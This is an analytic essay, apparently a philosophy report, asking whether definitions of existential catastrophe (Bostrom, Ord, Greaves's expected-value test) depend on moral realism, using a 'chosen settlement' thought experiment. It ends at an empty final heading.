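# Can existential catastrophe be defined without assuming moral realism?

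## What do "existential catastrophe" and "moral realism" mean?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's future or permanently ruins it. Human extinction is the clearest case. The term also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved. These cases are harder to define because the lost achievements must be worth having. A civilisation that permanently lost its capacity to torture people, for example, would not have suffered a catastrophe. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, so they can say that one future is better than another as a matter of fact. Many philosophers are not moral realists, and it is an open question whether they can use the concept too and what they would have to put in place of the realist's facts. That question belongs to metaethics, the study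 of what moral judgements mean and whether anything makes them true.

### Existential catastrophe

Most writers on the subject start from one of two definitions. Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines it as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself, rather than the chance that it will happen.

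Ord does not require the destruction of humanity's potential to be total. He leaves the threshold vague but insists that very little of the potential remains, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. "Humanity" also covers more than *Homo sapiens*. According to a companion post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who evolved or engineered themselves into another species would still count, and Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. The exact wording remains in dispute. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys a range of candidate definitions, which differ, for example, on whether to refer to lost potential or lost expected value.

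Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three permanent outcomes: human extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A collapse qualifies only if humans lose civilisation everywhere and never rebuild it. In a dystopia, civilisation survives but is, in Ord's words, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Someone with no opinion about ethics could tell whether humanity had died out, and probably whether civilisation had collapsed, but would need a view about value to recognise a dystopia.

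Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the entry on the subject on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it lasts because nobody can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want to live as they do.

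Ord's examples of the desired kind include worlds where people never recognise some important form of harm or injustice, commit themselves for ever to a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, without realising the difference in value.

An observer can condemn the world of the electric shocks, or that of Orwell's Party, on the grounds that all or most of its inhabitants hate it. This isn't true of a desired dystopia. Anyone who calls it a catastrophe must appeal to a standard other than the inhabitants' present wishes, and the realist's moral facts are an obvious candidate. Ord's wording leans toward realism, since people can "fail to recognise" an injustice only if it exists.

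His examples combine two kinds of mistake, though. If people replaced themselves with machines because they wrongly believed the machines had feelings, they would be mistaken about the machines. Given their own values, they might be horrified to learn the truth, and we can explain their mistake without appealing to moral facts. A much harder case is people who knew that the machines felt nothing and went ahead because they saw nothing valuable in feeling. If they are mistaken, they are mistaken about value, and it is fair to ask what makes it a mistake.

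Bostrom allows for this sort of error. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. He argues that even if everyone agreed on the wish, a potentially serious existential risk would remain, because they might unwisely choose a dismally flawed future that seemed to them the best possible. It is not obvious what "unwisely" can mean here if there is no truth about which futures are good apart from what people want.

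### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) illustrates this independence with a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if everyone believed otherwise. Its monetary value, however, depends on people, because it would be worth more if they all thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's composition in that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

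Jonathan Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people "cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are", just as they cannot make bombs safe by agreeing that they are safe. If he is right, a unanimous vote in favour of some future does not make that future good. A realist can still take the vote into account, however, by consistently holding, as an objective moral truth, that people ought to have whatever future they freely choose.

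Some authors use "realism" more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, last revised July 2026), a realist is anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Only some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought and practice. Joyce calls the broader view minimal realism and the view with independence robust realism. The difference matters for existential catastrophe because someone who thinks that a good future is simply one that people approve of can be a minimal realist but not a robust one. On that view, many claims about good futures are true, but their truth depends on people's approval. The dispute about freely chosen futures concerns robust realism, and from here on "realism" without an adjective means the robust view.

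Anti-realists deny moral realism but agree on little else. The easiest way to tell their main positions apart is to compare their accounts of the sentence "Stealing is wrong".

- Subjectivists think that someone's attitudes, actual or idealised, make moral claims true. On the simplest version, a speaker who utters the sentence reports that she disapproves of stealing, and she speaks truly if she does disapprove.
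- Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, which may differ between people or groups. The sentence might be true when a member of one society utters it and false when a member of another does.
- Constructivists think that moral truths are whatever follows from a practical standpoint or a suitable procedure. Stealing might be wrong, for instance, because people who had to agree on rules of property before knowing who would own what would all forbid it.
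- Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not, at bottom, describe facts. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this family of views, compared the sentence to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, which is neither true nor false.
- Error theorists think that moral claims do try to state facts and that all of them fail, because there are no such facts. Joyce compares them to atheists, who grant that a believer who says "God loves you" means to state a truth, and who deny that the world contains anything to make it true.

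Only some forms of relativism belong on the list. Joyce points out that a relativist could also be a realist, since someone might hold that different duties bind different castes and that this is an objective fact. Relativism competes with realism when it traces the differing standards to people's own attitudes or customs.

None of these positions includes a judgement about whether any particular future would be good or bad. Judgements about what is good, bad, right or wrong are first-order judgements, such as that stealing is wrong or that an eternity of idle comfort would be a waste. Geoff Sayre-McCord's *Metaethics* (2007) describes metaethics as the study of what such judgements presuppose, including what they mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. A person can change her first-order judgements without changing her metaethical views, and vice versa.

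The distinction between first-order ethics and metaethics is easy to lose when the subject is dystopia, because so much of the disagreement is about which futures are good or bad. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a world in which everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with it. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much positive experience as possible, might have to call it a dystopia, since it forgoes most of the value that humanity could have attained. A society of clever machines without consciousness would be a catastrophe on many moral theories, but perhaps not on one that gives priority to preventing suffering. Two realists could disagree about either case, and so could two expressivists.

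### How philosophers divide

The best available evidence on how many philosophers accept realism comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, to which 1,785 English-speaking philosophers responded (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). On the question "moral realism or moral anti-realism?", 1,719 people took some position, with 62.07% accepting or leaning towards realism, 26.12% accepting or leaning towards anti-realism, and 12.68% giving some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*).

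A separate question offered more specific options, and 1,024 people answered it. Respondents could endorse more than one, so the figures in the middle column add up to more than 100%.

| View | Endorsed it, alone or with others | Endorsed it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are natural facts) | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts are not natural facts) | 26.56% | 24.22% |
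| Constructivism | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |
| Other | 17.87% | not given |

The answers to the two questions do not match perfectly. Constructivism, expressivism and error theory add up to 29.79% in the right-hand column, whereas 25.77% chose anti-realism alone on the broader question. The smaller sample may explain some of the gap. Some constructivists may also call themselves realists in the wide sense, which the broader question allowed because it gave only the bare label. Joyce quotes a remark by Crispin Wright to the effect that a philosopher who announces that she is a realist about ethics has told most audiences very little.

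So the 62% is not a count of robust realists, and a majority would not prove realism true anyway. Still, the figures suggest that if only realists could make sense of "existential catastrophe", about a quarter of these philosophers would have to give up the term or find another meaning for it.

### The chosen settlement

Suppose that humanity debates its future openly for fifty years, without force or deception. Everyone alive then agrees to an arrangement that no one will ever be able to reverse. They and their descendants will live comfortable, contented lives, but there will be no further inquiry, ambition or expansion. This report calls that arrangement the chosen settlement. The example excludes ignorance, fear and deception because, when they are present, there is something wrong with the choice on nearly every theory, which makes it hard to think clearly about a freely chosen future.

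Humanity and civilisation both survive in the settlement. If it is an existential catastrophe, that is because humanity will never do all it could have done. Ord's reasoning seems to imply that it is one. In the passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He concedes that this may sound strange, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic.

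Like the child, the descendants in the settlement had no say in a decision that shaped their whole lives. But an uneducated adult can usually see from other people's lives what she has missed, and she may well resent it. The descendants have no one to compare themselves with, and by stipulation they resent nothing. If a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied, it is hard to say who has been harmed. Someone who still finds the settlement appalling needs to explain what standard it fails to meet.

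Two variants change who can complain about the settlement. In variant A, later generations come to regret the settlement they live in and cannot undo it. Their wishes conflict with those of the people who chose it, so "what people want" has no single answer until someone decides whose wishes count.

In variant B, everyone agrees to have no more children, and humanity ends when the last person dies. Nobody is killed, and nobody is left who could regret the decision. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even those that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign, so variant B appears to qualify without our having to ask whether anything valuable was lost.

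## Where do the standard definitions rely on a judgement of value?

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whether the chosen settlement counts as one. Most of the disagreement comes from a few words, such as "desirable", "flawed" and "value", which readers have to interpret before applying a definition to a hard case. Even when a definition contains no such word, the author usually made a judgement of value in deciding what to include.

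### Bostrom in 2002

The oldest definition, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), uses almost no value words, but Bostrom relies on a standard of value to explain what losing potential means. He calls a risk existential if an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He added "desirable" only later.

Bostrom compares risks to humankind with risks to individuals and groups. Some risks, such as a car theft or a recession, are endurable because the victims can recover or find ways to cope. Others are terminal, which for a single person includes death, severe and permanent brain injury, and a life sentence in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk to the whole of humankind. Bostrom counts a life sentence as terminal, even if the prisoner is healthy and well fed, because a terminal outcome either annihilates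 its victims or radically reduces their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to".

Judged by the victims' own aspirations, the chosen settlement is hard to fault, because the people in it have the life they aspire to. Similarly, a man who never wants to leave his room still has the life he aspires to after somebody locks the door.

Other parts of Bostrom's 2013 paper rely less on a judgement of value. The paper replaces the four classes of existential disaster he proposed in 2002 with four new ones. The 2002 classes refer to "posthumanity", a society of people whose capacities and lifespans technology has greatly increased. The 2013 classes refer instead to "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

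| Year | Class | What happens | Where a value judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | In the assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing |
| 2002 | Crunch | Human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity | Not in the wording |
| 2002 | Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | In "desirable" |
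| 2002 | Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses all or nearly all of the things we value | In "the things we value" |
| 2013 | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Not in the wording |
| 2013 | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Not in the wording |
| 2013 | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | In "dismally flawed" |
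| 2013 | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, which later events ruin for good | In "good prospects" |

The settlement looks like a crunch under Bostrom's 2002 list. He writes that a static social equilibrium that stops technological progress can cause a crunch, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society engineered to be content. A future can therefore be a crunch even if it frustrates nobody's aspirations. Bostrom does not discuss how this conflicts with his account of terminal risks.

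Bostrom admits that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. If a single uploaded mind, a copy of someone's brain running on a computer, became vastly more intelligent than everyone else and shaped the world to its own selfish preferences, almost any reasonable standard would condemn the result. But in other cases, a small change in the meaning of "desirable" has enormous consequences. If a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of those people would be dead without some breakthrough in extending or preserving life. In a note, he adds that the world's death rate, then 150,000 people a day, would already be part of a possibly existential disaster. Bostrom calls this a profound problem of axiology, the theory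 of what is valuable, and leaves it unsolved.

Bostrom judges whimpers by what "we" value. In the paper's appendix, future beings who spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" lose out to beings who spend everything on competing. The winners may not mind, and may not even be conscious, but Bostrom counts the outcome as a whimper if the loss is large enough by the standards of people today. So the paper contains at least two standards, the aspirations of those who suffer the outcome and the values of those now considering it. These conflict in the chosen settlement if people today value inquiry and ambition, because the settlers' descendants do not miss either.

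Bostrom also considers variant B, in which everyone agrees to have no more children. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope for this outcome, though he thinks it unlikely. If it really were better not to exist, he writes, as Silenus told King Midas in the Greek myth, then we should not count such an ending as an existential disaster. Collective suicide qualifies only if it is "erroneous". Classifying variant B under Bostrom's 2002 account therefore requires deciding whether the people who chose it were right about the value of existing.

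### Bostrom in 2013

By 2013 Bostrom had removed this condition. His definition now counts every extinction before technological maturity, and he states that it does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad, all things considered. One could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. The change makes extinction easier to classify, but it allows for catastrophes that nobody has reason to regret.

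The definition also makes the timing of a decision oddly important. In a note, Bostrom writes that humanity should ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, for the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation leads it to prefer a quick end. Using those means before technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe by definition. If humanity used them afterwards, for the same reasons, its extinction would not count as premature, so whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the decision had ruined good prospects, which is a question about value.

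Bostrom argues that a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so we have to specify a standard for evaluating outcomes before we can tell how serious a risk is, or whether it is a risk at all. He considers using a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a particular agent's preferences. That might suit an adviser whose job is to help that agent decide. He chooses "an ethically warranted assignment of value" instead, because he wants to know what a society's priorities ought to be. He does not say whether moral facts or something else would make an assignment warranted.

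He also does not try to settle which assignment is warranted. For simplicity, he assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. His conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and it stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives of normal length. Preventing their loss is overwhelmingly important if the value of lives adds up in this way. Someone who thought that a long history of contented people was about as good as a longer one would not be persuaded by this number.

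Bostrom describes the first two of the four classes in the 2013 list as purely descriptive and the other two as normative, and concludes that existential risk is in part an evaluative notion. He compares it to "democracy". We can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without making a normative judgement, but we may need one to classify other things. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that humanity's future had gone wrong if a small population lived in misery in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technologies lay unused. Other cases depend on the standard of value used. In another note, Bostrom suggests that if it is important to help animals that suffer in the wild, a technologically mature civilisation that never did so might be a flawed realisation. By a standard that ignored animals, the same civilisation might be a great success.

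The chosen settlement seems to be a case of what Bostrom calls plateauing, a kind of permanent stagnation in which progress levels off far below technological maturity. If so, it is an existential catastrophe by purely descriptive criteria, and we don't have to decide whether contentment is better than discovery.

Bostrom's stagnation class can be applied without a value judgement because Bostrom already made one when he counted stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He included it because he thinks the loss of mature technology is, on the face of it, enormous, since a mature civilisation could create things of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who cared only about contentment would have no reason to draw the line at technological maturity. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian", which seems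 a fair description of the stagnation class.

Suppose instead that the settlers had reached technological maturity before they settled, and then gave up most of their capabilities. Their descendants' daily lives might be the same as in the original case. But humanity would no longer have stagnated in Bostrom's sense, so the settlement would be an existential catastrophe only if it counted as a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination. He explains "dismally" flawed as allowing only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. Whether the settlement fits that description depends on how much of that value lay in contentment.

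### From potential to expected value

A separate difficulty led some philosophers to drop the word "potential". In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If we don't call this an existential catastrophe, we leave out the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. But if we do and humanity later escapes, its potential was not permanently destroyed. They conclude that potential is not something humanity simply has or lacks.

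They propose instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. To find the expected value of the future, we multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. When the regime takes over, most of the expected value is lost. If the last hope of escape later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost, and humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. If humanity escapes, expected value rises sharply. They call this an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

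They acknowledge that their definition depends heavily on the word "value", which they use for "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they add that "desirable future development" worked in the same way in Bostrom's definition. That is doubtful, because Bostrom considered a standard based on an agent's preferences and chose an ethically warranted one instead. The two standards agree only if what we want is also ethically warranted, which many people would deny in the case of the chosen settlement. It also matters who "we" are, because the settlement gives the people who agree to it what they want but may not give today's readers what they want.

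In *The Precipice*, five years later, Ord went back to "potential". In a note that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that he is deliberately not defining exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. The definition still needs some rule for this, because the set includes futures full of war and torture, and we lose nothing worth having when those become impossible. So Ord uses an evaluative word when he describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

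Greaves examines three ways to make "potential" precise, two of which Ord mentions in the note where he declines to define it. The first identifies potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. An attraction of this definition is that potential can shrink but never grow, since a future that has become impossible stays impossible. But it is not clear that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. If no future ever becomes impossible, nothing reduces our potential in this sense, and there are no existential catastrophes.

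Her other objection does not depend on freak events. In a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. To illustrate with numbers that are not hers, suppose that before the takeover humanity had an even chance of a future worth 200 and a future worth 0, so the expected value was 100. After the takeover, the chance of the future worth 200 is 1%, so the expected value is 2. The best possible future is still worth 200, so on the first reading humanity has lost no potential. Greaves concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe merely because it makes much worse futures much more probable. Capturing this requires a measure that takes account of probabilities. The obvious one is expected value, which is her second reading.

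On the third reading, humanity's potential is how well things could be expected to go if humanity followed the best course of action open to it. Greaves rejects this, since many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because humanity would not follow that course. The rulers of a global dictatorship, for example, are part of humanity. If everyone did what was best, they would presumably step down, so the dictatorship would not count as a catastrophe on this reading.

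She concludes that a definition in terms of potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one in terms of expected value, and that the latter is less confusing. She does not claim that the argument is conclusive. Someone could still prefer the third reading and argue that a humanity which misuses its opportunities has not lost them. That would make little difference to the case of the chosen settlement, since even the best conduct afterwards could not undo it. All three readings require ranking futures as better or worse, so they all rely on a standard of value.

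### Greaves's test

Greaves turns the idea into a formula. Let V be a function that gives each possible future a number for how good it is, and let E[V] be the expected value of the future as things stand. Let C be the event that we want to classify, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α(E[V] − E[V given X]).

The left-hand side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, which Greaves uses to measure what humanity's future is worth. C is therefore an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than a fraction α of what extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks it appropriate for the choice to be somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in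 the same way.

On a simple reading of "given C", discovering an existential catastrophe can itself count as one. Suppose that a dictatorship has become permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, so the formula would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened earlier and that the discovery is only evidence of it. She therefore takes "given C" to mean "if C happened", where C changes only what it would cause (an operation called counterfactual imaging). Discovering that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so on her reading the discovery is not an existential catastrophe. The distinction makes little difference to the chosen settlement, where the agreement itself causes the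 limits on the future.

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this requirement, it would include a case where a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which everything returns to normal. She allows that one could drop probabilities and count any event that in fact destroys most of the future's value. Under that definition, helping someone across the road might be an existential catastrophe if, by a series of accidents, it led to a permanent tyranny a century later. She finds that result a little strange, though not clearly wrong.

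To apply the formula to the chosen settlement, we must choose V. Suppose two people agree about all the facts, including how everyone in the settlement will live and how probable each alternative is. One judges futures by how contented people are, and the other by how much they discover and achieve. Both give humanity's expected future a value of 100 and immediate extinction a value of 0. Let α be 0.5, so that an event must destroy more than 50 units of expected value to count as an existential catastrophe.

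| Standard | Expected future | Extinction | Settlement | Loss | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | No |
| Discovery and achievement | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Yes |

Both people have applied the definition correctly. They disagree because they put different functions into the formula, so no further information about the settlement would make them agree. The result also depends on the choice of α. If α were 0.9, the threshold would be 90, and the settlement would not be an existential catastrophe by either standard.

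The example also counts against the claim in *Democratising Risk* that the definitions based on expected value are more abstract than Bostrom's but very similar. They may be similar in practice, when people define V using something like Bostrom's simplified assumptions about the value of lives. But the formula doesn't mention technology, and someone who takes V to be contentment can reach the opposite verdict from Bostrom's stagnation clause.

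### What can serve as V

The unit and zero point of V in the example are arbitrary. Suppose we replace V with 3V + 7 throughout. The expected future is now worth 307, extinction 7, and the settlement 277 by the contentment standard and 67 by the discovery standard. The settlement's losses are then 30 and 240. Extinction would destroy 300, so the threshold is 150, and the verdicts are the same as before.

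Adding 7 to the value of every future adds 7 to every expected value, and the 7s cancel when we subtract one expected value from another. Multiplying every value by 3 makes both sides of the inequality three times as large, so the larger side stays larger. The same holds for any added constant and any positive multiplier. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the temperature readings but not whether one rise in temperature is more than half of another.

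Without the comparison with extinction, whether an event destroyed more than half of the expected value would depend on where we put zero. By the discovery standard, the settlement reduces the expected value from 100 to 20, a loss of 80%. Adding 1,000 to the value of every future changes neither the futures nor their ranking, but the expected value then falls from 1,100 to 1,020, a loss of about 7%. Greaves notes that her version doesn't presuppose a privileged zero, because it defines the value of humanity's future as a difference.

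This matters because preferences do not fix a zero or a unit. Decision theorists work out a person's utility function from the gambles she would accept. For instance, if she prefers an even chance of the best or the worst outcome to getting a third outcome for certain, the third must be less than halfway up her scale. If her preferences are consistent enough, a utility function represents them all, but so does any function we get by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. A definition that gave different results for these functions could not use her preferences as its standard. Greaves's formula gives the same result for all of them, so V can be the utility function of any agent whose preferences are consistent enough.

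V could be the utility function of an agent with terrible preferences. If it belonged to a loyal member of Orwell's Party who wanted the Party to rule for ever, the Party's overthrow might well count as an existential catastrophe. The calculation would contain no mistake, so if we think the answer is wrong, we have to object to the choice of V, as Bostrom in effect did when he set aside the preferences of particular agents.

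Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest filling in what "we" want, but this takes more work because each member of a group has their own utility function. We can't just add the functions up, because if we triple the numbers in one person's function, it still represents her preferences exactly but her influence on the total triples. Someone has to decide how to put different people's utilities on a common scale, and people's preferences alone don't determine how.

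In Greaves's version, the probabilities are those that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a particular time. She accepts that the same event may therefore be an existential catastrophe relative to one evaluator and not to another. She treats V as fixed. Mathematically, V could also vary with the evaluator, but whether such a definition would still capture what people mean by "catastrophe" is a philosophical question.

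### When extinction would not be a great loss

The formula accepts any utility function, but it does not give sensible results for all of them. For example, a pessimist who thinks the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness might give it an expected value of −10 and immediate extinction a value of 0. With α at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. An event that changes nothing destroys no expected value, so the left-hand side is 0. Since 0 is greater than −5, the event counts as an existential catastrophe.

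Some improvements also qualify as existential catastrophes. An event that raised the expected value from −10 to −6 would give −4 on the left side of the inequality, which is greater than −5. Extinction would not qualify, since it gives −10. The pessimist might accept that extinction doesn't qualify, but she would hardly call it a catastrophe when things stay the same or get better.

It is also not enough for the expected value of the future to be slightly above that of extinction. Someone might again give extinction a value of 0, but expect either a wonderful future worth 1,000 or a dreadful one worth −998, with equal probability. Her expected value is 1, so an event has to destroy only 0.5 to count as an existential catastrophe. An event that shifted 0.03 percentage points of probability from the wonderful future to the dreadful one would destroy about 0.6, and so would count.

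Greaves avoids these results by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She warns that her definitions pick out very bad events only if this is true. This assumption is a further judgement of value, and it is controversial. As she notes, it follows naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, at least if we expect most future lives to be good. It is much less secure for those who think that preventing suffering is far more important than adding happiness, or that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without them. It is also unclear what "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of outcomes to how they affect particular people, imply about the assumption.

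Greaves observes that people who do not think extinction very bad probably still need the concept of an existential catastrophe. They could, for example, regard a permanent global tyranny as a disaster. For them, the definition needs a benchmark other than extinction, and she expects the right one to depend on why they hold this view. If their reason is the harm that humans do to animals, she suggests that the benchmark could be the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent, leaving out the effects on animals.

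## Does a definition that mentions value assume moral realism?

Every definition so far relies at some point on a standard of value. Whether using such a definition commits someone to moral realism depends on whose views the standard must be independent of. For desired dystopias to be possible, people must be able to choose a future and be wrong about it, so the standard must be independent of what those people think. It could still depend on what other people think, in which case moral realism would not be needed to make it correct.

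### The argument from the word "desirable"

Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Someone might argue from this wording to moral realism as follows:

1. If humanity survives, it has suffered an existential catastrophe only if it has lost its potential for desirable development.
2. It cannot have had that potential unless some possible futures are desirable.
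3. No future is desirable unless some things are good whatever anyone thinks about them.
4. So if humanity survives, it can have suffered an existential catastrophe only if moral realism is true.

The argument leaves out premature extinction, which Bostrom counts in any case.

Even if the argument is sound, the definition does not assume realism. A dictionary can define "witch" as a woman with magical powers without implying that witches exist. Similarly, an anti-realist could accept Bostrom's definition and conclude that nothing short of extinction is an existential catastrophe. That conclusion would be awkward for her if she also thinks the permanent rule of Orwell's Party would be an existential catastrophe.

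Most anti-realists can avoid this conclusion by denying the third premise. A subjectivist thinks that a future is desirable if the relevant people want it, or would want it under the right conditions. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, analyses the desirable as what we would desire if we were fully informed and rational. Comfort works in a similar way. A bed is comfortable because of how it feels to the people who lie on it, and nobody infers from this that there are no comfortable beds. Asserting the third premise against a subjectivist without further argument assumes the point in dispute.

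A realist might reply that "desirable" does not work like "comfortable", because calling a future desirable means that it deserves to be wanted, whether or not anyone would want it. In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane (2016) discusses an argument that depends on a similar claim about meaning. Its premises are that nothing matters objectively and that to matter just is to matter objectively. It follows that nothing matters.

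Kahane introduces the argument through a story told by R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who denied that moral claims describe facts. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read Camus, concluded that nothing mattered, and fallen into despair. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and suggested that we use it to express concern, so we can always ask whose concern is being expressed. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things and, by Hare's account, recovered.

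Derek Parfit, the best-known recent defender of objective values, thought Hare had given the guest the wrong answer. In Parfit's view, the guest was mistaken about the world, since suffering, for example, really does matter. In Kahane's terms, Parfit rejected the first premise and Hare the second. But J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, had pointed out that realists could be right about what "matters" means while anti-realists are right about what exists. In that case, the guest's original belief that nothing matters was correct.

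Kahane observes that few philosophers explicitly accept both premises, although there are powerful arguments for each. The third premise of the argument about "desirable" is his second premise applied to futures. Only anti-realists who accept this third premise, mainly error theorists, must conclude that no future is desirable.

### Can everyone be wrong?

A stronger argument for realism starts from desired dystopias, the unanimous wish to the genie, and the "erroneous" collective suicide that Bostrom counts as an existential risk. In each case, most or all of the people involved seem to make the same mistake together. The argument is:

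1. A future can be an existential catastrophe even if everyone involved freely chose it.
2. In such a case, everyone involved was wrong about how good the future would be.
3. If everyone involved can be wrong about how good a future is, its goodness does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. So the goodness of a future does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

The second premise has exceptions, because people sometimes choose what they believe to be worse. A selfish generation might choose an easy life, knowing that its descendants would suffer for it. But nobody in the chosen settlement is knowingly doing wrong, so if the settlement is a catastrophe, the people who agreed to it were mistaken.

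The third premise is false. "Everyone involved" means the people who made the choice, and they were wrong when they made it. Their attitudes at that time are only some of the attitudes that could set the standard. Suppose an eighteen-year-old has her boyfriend's name tattooed on her neck. She is sure it is a good idea, but at thirty she is equally sure it was a terrible one. We can say she made a mistake without believing in any facts about the objective value of tattoos, because we can judge the decision by what she wanted later. If her whole school year had got tattoos on the same day, they could all have been mistaken in the same way, even though they all agreed at the time.

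For a choice about humanity's future, there are at least three standards besides the choosers' present attitudes:

- **Our own attitudes.** If we value discovery, we can judge that the settlers gave up too much, as we can judge that people in the past were wrong to accept slavery.
- **Their descendants' attitudes.** By this standard the settlement is a mistake in variant A, where later generations regret it, but apparently not in the original case, where they are content. Variant B has no descendants to ask.
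- **The choosers' own attitudes on further reflection.** They might have overlooked something that would change their minds, though this is harder to believe after fifty years of open debate.

These standards can lead to different conclusions, and an anti-realist needs some reason for choosing among them. But everyone who agreed to the settlement could have been wrong by any of these standards, and each standard depends on some attitudes.

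Even a theory that ties each person's reasons to her own attitudes, such as that of the prominent anti-realist Sharon Street, allows for error. In a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a collection of essays on Parfit edited by Peter Singer, Sepielli notes that Street's position easily allows any given agent to be wrong about what she ought to do. That alone does not show that all agents could be wrong at once, but on a view like Street's they could, because each person could misjudge what follows from her own values and the facts. The settlers, for example, might all value curiosity more deeply than they realise and agree to an arrangement that gives it no outlet. Such a view does rule out a mistake that no one's values, correctly applied, would reveal.

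### What realism adds

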